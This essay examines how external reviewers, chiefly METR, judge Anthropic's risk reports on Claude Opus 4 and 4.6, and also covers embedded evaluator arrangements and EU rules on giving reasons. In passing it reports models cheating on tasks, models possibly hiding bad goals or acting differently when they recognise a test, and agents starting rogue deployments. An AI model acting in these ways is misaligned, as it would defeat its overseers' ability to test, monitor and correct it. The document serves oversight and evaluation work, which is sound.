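A reviewer can accept a claim and still find the argument for it weak. METR's definition of agreement allows this because it covers evidence "from other sources" as well as evidence in the report. For Opus 4.6, METR drew on its own measurements of the model and on outside research. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but found significant issues in the reasoning.

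A drawback of the severity scale is that a reviewer who already accepts the conclusion for other reasons can hardly call any flaw critical, because the scale rates each flaw by its effect on the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer of Heron 2 had privately run a trial in which 3,000 untrained volunteers all failed to get a usable protocol. Even if the company's calculation about account limits were worthless, the reviewer would still agree with the conclusion and mark the calculation as a significant issue at most.

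A reviewer can avoid this problem by also stating whether the report's own evidence is enough to establish the verdict. METR did this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Private answers from the company create a similar difficulty, because they can satisfy reviewers without changing the document. METR reduced one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic explained how it had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, including a basic human check of the 4% on which the scan had failed. Readers of the original report did not have that information. A reviewer judging whether the written reasons support the decision should keep the issue open until the company adds its answer to the document.

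Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

### Checking the redactions and making recommendations

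For each redaction, METR considers its general nature and scope, whether the stated reason is right, whether it fairly balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether it conceals anything material to METR's disagreements. Anthropic made five redactions to the Opus 4.6 report and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside, but it did not think any of the five redactions significantly reduced the public's understanding of the risk.

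Checking redactions can also improve the public version. In the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted material on how much Opus 4 differed from earlier models, because the claims about the model's limited ability depended on that material. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers learned what kind of evidence existed but still had to trust the figure.

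Recommendations are most useful when each one would strengthen a particular claim. METR suggested that Anthropic increase its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. METR also suggested reserving some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, so that a good result on them would be better evidence of the model's general behaviour.

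### Opus 4: agreement that relied on a weak model

METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It accepted the company's conclusion on each of nine routes to catastrophe, and the company's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.

The main disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic argued that it could not do so reliably on complex tasks. METR thought that hiding a bad goal, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. In that case the model could behave well whenever it recognised a test, and the alignment tests would be less informative than Anthropic claimed. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities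 were so limited, though both reasons would weaken as models improved.

Much of the review's value came before publication. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 minor and 3 significant, because Anthropic had addressed many of the criticisms. These changes improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final review cannot tell how good Anthropic's first attempt was.

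METR handled this better the next time. It reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of the Opus 4.6 report, then a revised version from 3 March. The revisions allowed METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the earlier one, because it covers the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026).

### Opus 4.6: agreement that relied on weeks of use

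METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It found the information sufficient for almost every claim it scored and raised no critical issues. But it found significant issues in the reasoning for three of the four general claims, and it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

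One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on invented scenarios, and METR expected models to recognise many of them as artificial. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some bad behaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way. Still, an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour might also miss something worse.

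METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, though it did not know how much. A company that wants to clarify survey answers should follow up with a sample of all respondents, including those who gave the reassuring answer.

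METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities, but it did not say how much less. The uneventful weeks are reasonable evidence about the model's capabilities, because many people were trying to get impressive results from it and some would have publicised a surprising success. They are much weaker evidence against hidden sabotage, because if the model had inserted poisoned data or a concealed flaw in February, the effects might not appear until Anthropic trained a later model.

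That evidence also did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR therefore agreed about the risk as it looked in March, which does not show that the release was justified by what Anthropic knew in February. A reviewer should date the evidence it relies on, just as a company should date its reasons.

### Who may review, and when Anthropic must allow it

Anthropic has written much of this procedure into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under section 3.6, reviewers of a Risk Report must address whether its information is adequate, whether its analysis is rigorous, any key claims they disagree with, and how the risk could be reduced further. They must also assess the redactions by the same criteria METR used, and Anthropic will ask them to publish written findings.

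Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly with how such tests can mislead. The reviewers, their superiors and their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. A looser rule excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers could apparently qualify. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve its choice.

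The policy gives outside reviewers broad access to the report. At least one reviewer must see each section, and Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But Anthropic can wait up to a week after sending the report to the board and the Trust before sharing it with reviewers, and then asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so an outside review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust begin their own review, and may require this later.

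Reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. This is an improvement on the Opus 4.6 review, for which METR agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor issue to protect confidential details. METR was also free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have attracted attention.

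An external review is mandatory if the Trust requests one, or if a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic told investors that it had met part of this threshold, but judged that its newest model had not, so it is somewhat unclear whether a review is now mandatory without a request. In other cases, Anthropic says it is working towards public review.

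As far as the public record shows, outsiders have reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report only in parts. METR has reviewed the section on automated research. In mid-October the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The policy allows this division of labour, which makes sense because few people are expert in both subjects. But somebody also needs to review the overall assessment of risk, because a fault in one chapter might undermine another.

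### Building an independent case

A reviewer who starts from the developer's document works from the questions the developer chose. METR could dispute Anthropic's eight routes to sabotage, but it mostly checked claims that Anthropic had chosen to make. An independent assessor chooses the question and collects the evidence to answer it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR confidential information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR ran its own tests and also used the findings of a recent exercise in which one of its staff worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the company's defences.

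METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that could survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

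In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had agreed that a persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic added little risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible, because staff could probably find and stop a small rogue deployment before it did much harm. But a reader who saw only "very low" in Anthropic's report would not learn that such a deployment might be able to start. An assessor who chooses the question can reveal facts that the developer's framing makes less visible.

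The developer's case still needs review after an independent assessment. METR's finding about four companies is little evidence of whether any one of them had good written reasons for a particular release, because the assessor may have good evidence that the company never considered. For Heron 2, an independent trial might prove that the filters work while the company's memo relies on a poor comparison with doctoral students. Someone would have to read the memo to discover that the company might make the same mistake with Heron 3.

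METR disclosed limits on its independence. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their confidential information. They could also remove such information, and METR would mention the removal only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its judgment about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice, but depending on a company's goodwill gives an assessor a reason to demand stronger support for criticism than for praise.

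### How reliable are reviewers?

Expert readers can find different faults in the same argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell and colleagues (2006) found fallacies in real safety arguments, but their readers did not always identify the same ones. A grid makes reviewers' judgments easier to compare, but it does not make them correct. Two members of a review team could therefore score every claim separately before discussing it, as Reed and colleagues mostly did with their checklist, and publish how often they agreed.

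A more direct check would be to plant ten errors, such as a trial that used the wrong version of the model, in a copy of the Heron 2 safety case and count how many the reviewers find. METR recommended that Anthropic attack its own review processes to find their weaknesses, and external review could be tested the same way.

Even perfect reasoning in a justification cannot make up for poor tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results show much about how a model behaves outside the settings in which researchers test it. A reviewer who confirms that a developer reported a score accurately may therefore still not know whether the score predicts the model's behavior in other settings.

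Readers also need to know how the reviewer worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes that evaluators report who they are, what they examined, their methods, their access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who checked the results. METR's reviews already contain much of this, including the veto and the single staff interview. Such details are most useful when they are embarrassing. If METR had written only "we interviewed employees", the review would have sounded much more reassuring.

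The depth of a review matters as much as its candour. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. Stating the level would stop a company from advertising a brief reading of its documents as a full investigation. METR's two sabotage reviews would probably fall towards the lower end, since they relied largely on what Anthropic said in its report and answers.

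### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Such access could move reviewers up these levels, because they would no longer have to ask the company for each document. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

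Anthropic then kept much of its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team works separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

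Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. Reuters described three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Its review of the August chapter on biological weapons is therefore less independent than METR's work, although a reader of both might assume they were equally independent.

The choice of Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead its work, raises a different problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This rule is sensible because an evaluator with another large contract at the company can lose money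 by giving an honest answer. It is harder to avoid having the company pay for the evaluation itself until a regulator or an independent fund can pay instead.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may not redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish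 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The assessors will look at how models behave and whether OpenAI would detect bad behaviour. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. To check this, a reviewer would need to see how people inside the company make decisions. An assessor with excellent access to Heron 2's training data and test results could confirm every figure in the safety case and never see the email reading "we ship whatever the volunteers find".

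## A worked example: a verdict that was right and reasons that were not enough

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a five-page section on automated research, short enough to check line by line. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed with this verdict but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

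### From the survey to the verdict

Anthropic was worried about three kinds of harm. Rapid automated research could give one country or group a sudden lead in technology. Models with dangerous goals could exploit the technology they helped create. Automated AI research could also speed up AI development, which would bring many other risks closer. Anthropic thought the stakes could be a multiple of those in any other threat it examined, but its staff had not agreed on a probability.

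Anthropic first claims that Opus 4.6 cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If so, the model cannot fully automate AI research, and presumably cannot automate other fields either, since Anthropic treats AI research as an "early proxy" for them. Anthropic concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The only safeguards it lists are continued monitoring of the models' research ability and checks for dangerous goals, so the verdict depends almost entirely on what the model cannot do.

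Anthropic first wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low". Later, in its overall assessment, it called the risk "very low" because of the same limits. It did not explain the difference.

The table shows the evidence it offered.

| Evidence | Result | Value for ruling out the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Unclear, because Anthropic gives no score that would be worrying |
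| Internal tests of machine-learning work | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out an entry-level researcher's ability | None |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold | The main support |
| Trend in the performance of successive models | Fairly steady exponential progress | Weak, because Anthropic has "low confidence" in it |

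The score of 0.613 does not prove that Opus 4.6 is as good as a junior researcher. The test's designer had set the limit of 0.6 by judgment, and a model can do well on small, tidy projects without being able to do the job. But Anthropic had meant to use a score below the limit as evidence of safety. Without that evidence, it relied mainly on the survey.

### What sixteen answers can show

Anthropic asked whether better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as different as 1% and 49%. Fifteen people eventually gave this answer, and their average estimate could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 50%. METR considered this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people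 write in any percentage.

The small sample also matters, though METR rated this a minor issue. Even if all 16 people had clearly answered "below 50%" and were a random sample of similar staff, about 17% of similar employees could still disagree. This follows from the calculation used for Heron 2's volunteers, since 0.83^16 is about 5%.

The real result was weaker, because five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. By the same method, as many as 55% of similar staff could dissent, so the original answers did not establish even that most such employees thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. Anthropic could have reduced the 17% to 1% by getting the same answer from about 300 people, but all of them could have chosen "below 50%" while believing that the chance was 49%.

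None of these percentages is the probability of a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is *a* × *h*, where *a* is the probability that the model can automate research and *h* is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it can. If *h* were 1 in 100, an invented figure, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 when *a* is 1% and about 1 in 200 when *a* is 49%. With stakes as high as Anthropic described, few people would call the second figure very low. Automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher, so *a* should be lower than the staff's estimates. This gives Anthropic a partial answer, but it did not ask the staff how much lower *a* should be.

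### How Anthropic asked, and whom

At the top of the survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", Anthropic told staff that it would be a main input for deciding whether the model needed ASL-4, the next safety level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate the model's ability. Lerner and Tetlock's research on accountability gives some reason to agree, because people who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them.

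Anthropic then contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. It explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers biases the result in the company's favor, because mistakes in the reassuring answers go uncorrected.

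One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this treated a missing response as a negative one.

Anthropic had included people from general research channels and maintenance roles to make the sample more representative. Such a sample is good for estimating how much a typical employee gains from the model, but less useful for estimating what the model could do with the best possible software. People who rarely use the model may not know this upper limit, and METR particularly doubted that they could judge it. Some respondents had also used earlier versions of the model instead of the final one.

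METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical of people's estimates in general. The survey gives some support for this. Staff thought Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes the model's system card as giving a mean of 152%. Different jobs may benefit by different amounts, but estimates this far apart suggest that people were also measuring different things. Anthropic pointed out that the estimates were more modest than in earlier surveys of heavy users, but surveying different people could by itself explain the drop.

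### Two gaps that a better survey would not have closed

Even if the survey had been perfect and had shown that Opus 4.6 could not replace anyone at Anthropic, the argument would still need reasons to think that the result applies to fields other than AI research, and that a model that cannot fully automate the work poses a low risk.

Anthropic listed robotics, energy and cyberwarfare among the fields that worried it, but used AI research as a proxy because it understood that field best. That explains the choice but does not show that models will automate AI research first. METR thought they probably would, but wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic could have supported the claim with trials of how much models help specialists, comparisons with human experts, or accounts from people who had tried to automate their own work. For a field in which models were still very weak, a simple test might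 have been enough. Cyberwarfare is the most obvious field that models might automate before AI research, because a model can attack practice systems thousands of times without a laboratory and learn immediately whether it succeeded.

The other, larger gap is that AI can speed up research dramatically while people still choose its direction. METR gave the example of models that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results. If this work takes up a share *s* of researchers' time and the models reduce that time to almost nothing, research can go up to 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Research could go twice as fast if *s* were 50%, and five times as fast if *s* were 80%. Shortages of computing power would reduce the gain, but a company could still reach a dangerous pace with a model that cannot replace any researcher.

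Anthropic had evidence on this point but did not use it. A median gain of 100% means the typical respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. Anthropic's threshold at the time was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall. Under the first reading, the survey's median would have suggested that the model had already reached the threshold. The staff's estimates may well be too high, but Anthropic needed to explain to readers why they did not matter.

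In the same section of the Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its models could not "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. It said this followed from the preceding analysis, but that analysis was almost entirely about full automation. Only the trend in model performance, in which Anthropic had low confidence, was of much relevance to acceleration. That trend also shows a change only after better models exist. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently new methods use computing power.

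### Why METR agreed anyway

METR had evidence that was not in the report. It had measured the length of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models could handle, and it had early results from another test, MirrorCode. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

METR had used similar evidence in its sabotage review. Here, the evidence against full automation is good, but the evidence against acceleration inside an AI company is much weaker, because outsiders can hardly see such acceleration. METR's ratings reflect some of this doubt. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the overall risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to show that the risk was low.

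METR wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. That is a demanding claim, and METR would have lacked enough evidence to agree with it. This does not mean METR would have thought a catastrophe likely.

Anthropic also had better evidence than it published. It privately gave METR details of how staff used the model, its results on a combined index of capabilities, and examples of its mistakes. METR found that this information meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. The examples of mistakes might have helped readers most, because a specialist can judge from a failed project whether better software would have saved it, but can learn very little from a tick beside "below 50%".

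The review leaves open whether Anthropic reached its verdict soundly, because METR saw only part of what the company knew, and the months of public use came after the verdict.

METR marked none of the flaws as critical. But it explained that without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the flaws critical if the answers were inadequate.

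### The terms of the review and the expected correction

Anthropic gave its private supplement to a small METR team on 6 March. The supplement included the survey questions, details of the follow-up and Anthropic's internal review of the report. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

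The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before publication and removed nothing. It could also veto publication, as it could with the sabotage review. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

The original version of the review covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version takes into account two changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered the main question. It would also add the word "modest", which it had left out when describing the software improvements staff were asked to imagine. Without that word, the result seemed to rule out more than it did, because people who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have expected more from a major effort.

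These changes removed one significant issue and one minor issue from the review. Four significant issues remained, all about the reasoning, and METR's conclusion stayed the same. METR recommended that readers use the original version and promised another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion.

### A justification that would pass

Anthropic could have written an adequate justification in February without running another test. The version below uses facts Anthropic already had, except for the deadline and the conditions for ending the verdict, which are invented.

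> This verdict covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model of ours, causes a catastrophe by automating AI research. We judge the risk to be low, with substantial uncertainty. Our automated tests no longer help us rule it out. On one set of research tasks the model scored 0.613, above our limit of 0.6. We therefore asked 16 technical staff whether modest improvements to its software could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%, and five answered otherwise. We questioned only those five again, and four then said it was unlikely, while one never gave a direct answer. We cannot conclude from these answers that the chance is very small. Our main reason is that the model cannot manage a vague task for a week or judge which work matters most. We attach examples. The model might still speed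 up research without replacing anyone. The median respondent thought it doubled their productivity, though such estimates are unreliable. Our measure of overall progress has been fairly steady for about a year, but we have low confidence in it. We have not studied other fields closely enough to include them, and will consult specialists by 31 May. The verdict expires then, or earlier if the model completes a week-long research project unaided or if progress rises above the trend.

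The verdict is weaker than the original and covers only one field. Anthropic used suitable wording elsewhere in the same report, where it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A critic could still argue that the model's failures are too few or too easy to fix, but would have examples to examine.

The more cautious verdict could have meant more work for Anthropic, which had said that its Risk Reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less confident about the model's limits. It could also have led to less flattering headlines.

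In May, Anthropic could have added a dated entry saying that METR's tests and months of public use had made it more confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic would also have had to reconsider the verdict, because progress had risen above the trend in April.

### How Anthropic argued the point later

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. After that leap, Anthropic could no longer rely on steady progress as a sign that AI was not speeding up its research. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic accepted that the gains were above the previous trend but attributed them to advances made by human researchers.

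This is a different argument, and to assess it a reader would have to know which advances caused the leap and how much the researchers had used AI to make them. Two months earlier, the typical respondent to Anthropic's survey had claimed that AI doubled their productivity, so human and AI contributions may be hard to separate.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before. Webull (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs that its models' ability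 to do research was improving faster.

Anthropic had now at least partly addressed the gap about acceleration. Its claim is still hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. Anthropic also treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a possible early warning. thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the danger Anthropic has in mind is far more extreme, equivalent to increasing the resources behind AI progress at least a thousandfold within a year. On this view, the risk could still be low just after the threshold is crossed. This helps explain how METR could later accept that the risk from the July models was low while finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

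The August report also covers other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development. This is better than assuming that AI research can stand in for all of them, but the evidence is thin. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview. In biotechnology, the people Anthropic consulted thought physical bottlenecks still kept AI from having much effect.

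For AI research itself, Anthropic added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems Mythos Preview could solve reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

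This evidence is easier to dispute than a survey answer, and a later reader can see whether the gap is closing. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, so a model might reach 85% and still choose poor projects, or score 70% and greatly speed up the company's work. Anthropic would need to explain why 85% is the right figure, just as it needed to explain what the 0.6 limit meant.

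Anthropic had also changed the comparison. In February it argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, and in August that its models could not replace its entire research staff. The new claim is closer to the actual danger, but the old one included a safety margin, because a model that could replace a beginner would still be far from replacing the whole staff. That margin was disappearing. thezvi writes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were starting to think that models could replace junior employees within several months. A reader comparing the reports needs Anthropic to say whether it could still make the February claim.

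The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 later reached the same verdict on the threshold, again with some uncertainty. If Anthropic can no longer argue that its models cannot automate research, it will have to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Its plans include stronger security, logs of all critical AI development and better checks for dangerous behaviour. thezvi objects that these would not prevent a loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power or excessively fast progress. The first objection is too harsh, since checks for dangerous behaviour could help to prevent a loss of control. It is much harder to see how any of these safeguards would stop a sudden shift in the balance of power if the models worked exactly as Anthropic intended.

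## How a company's reasons differ from a regulator's

METR could tell Anthropic that its evidence did not establish the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic was free to keep the model in use. A regulator can overrule the company. Because a regulator can take something away from people against their will, the law sets requirements for how it justifies its decisions that mostly do not apply to companies. The main example of such a regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

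| | A developer releasing a model in Europe | The Commission restricting that model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the reasons address | The AI Office, and often customers, researchers and the press | The company, and the judges who may review the decision |
| What compels them | The AI Act, and the company's own promises | The EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the AI Act |
| Who must prove what | The company must justify accepting the risk | The Commission must justify interfering |
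| Evidence within reach | Everything the company has, including tests it never mentions | What it asks for, plus its own tests |
| What may stay secret | Whatever the company redacts, within the law and its own policy | Business secrets and the Commission's internal papers |
| Who can overturn the decision | The company's own leaders, or a regulator | The EU's courts |
| What follows if the reasons are inadequate | Criticism and possibly a fine, though the model may stay available | A court can annul the decision, even if it was right |

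Both burdens of proof may go unmet, with a company unable to show that its model is safe and the Commission unable to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic described biological risk in similar terms in early 2026. In that situation, the model stays on the market until the Commission finds a reason to act that will hold up in court.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". Under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016), the right to good administration includes a duty on EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. People also have a right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would harm them, and a right to see their own file, subject to confidentiality. The article binds the EU's institutions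 and agencies, so a developer that releases a model does not have to give anyone a hearing under it.

EU courts ask whether an institution's reasons are clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a judge to check whether it was lawful. The institution need not discuss every fact. It normally has to give its reasons with the decision and cannot produce them for the first time in court, a rule close to the American one in *Chenery*. If the reasons are inadequate, the court can annul the decision without deciding whether it was correct. The institution may then reach the same result with a proper explanation.

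A regulator's duty to give reasons mostly applies when it acts. If the Commission never opens proceedings over a dangerous model, it generally has no decision to explain. Its procedural rules require a formal decision to close proceedings, but it can avoid that by not opening them. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company must justify releasing a model but doesn't have to submit a Model Report if it holds the model back. As a result, there may be nobody who has to explain in public why a model of doubtful safety is still on sale.

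### Powers over the company, and the company's rights

The European Commission can request documents and information from a company, but *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a large-scale danger, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A demand for access to a model must give reasons as well as a purpose.

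*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a company for safeguards when the Commission's own tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the article doesn't apply the same standard to those requests. Even a request for a recall, the most drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A careful regulator would hold itself to the higher standard anyway, since a court would expect stronger reasons for withdrawing a product than for adding a filter to it.

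Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. If a company's justification were poor but the model seemed harmless, the Commission could not use that power to order a better justification. It could still fine the company under Article 101 for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other measures, judges usually annul or uphold the Commission's decision and leave any new decision to the Commission.

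The company's rights come partly from an older European Union law on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. *Article 94*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, gives AI companies the protections in Article 18 of that regulation. The authority must state the "exact grounds" of its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

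*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for testing models and imposing fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The European Commission can demand any level of access that a company gives its own employees, including access to the model's weights, and can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. When it judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR has had to negotiate for this kind of access, and companies can refuse it.

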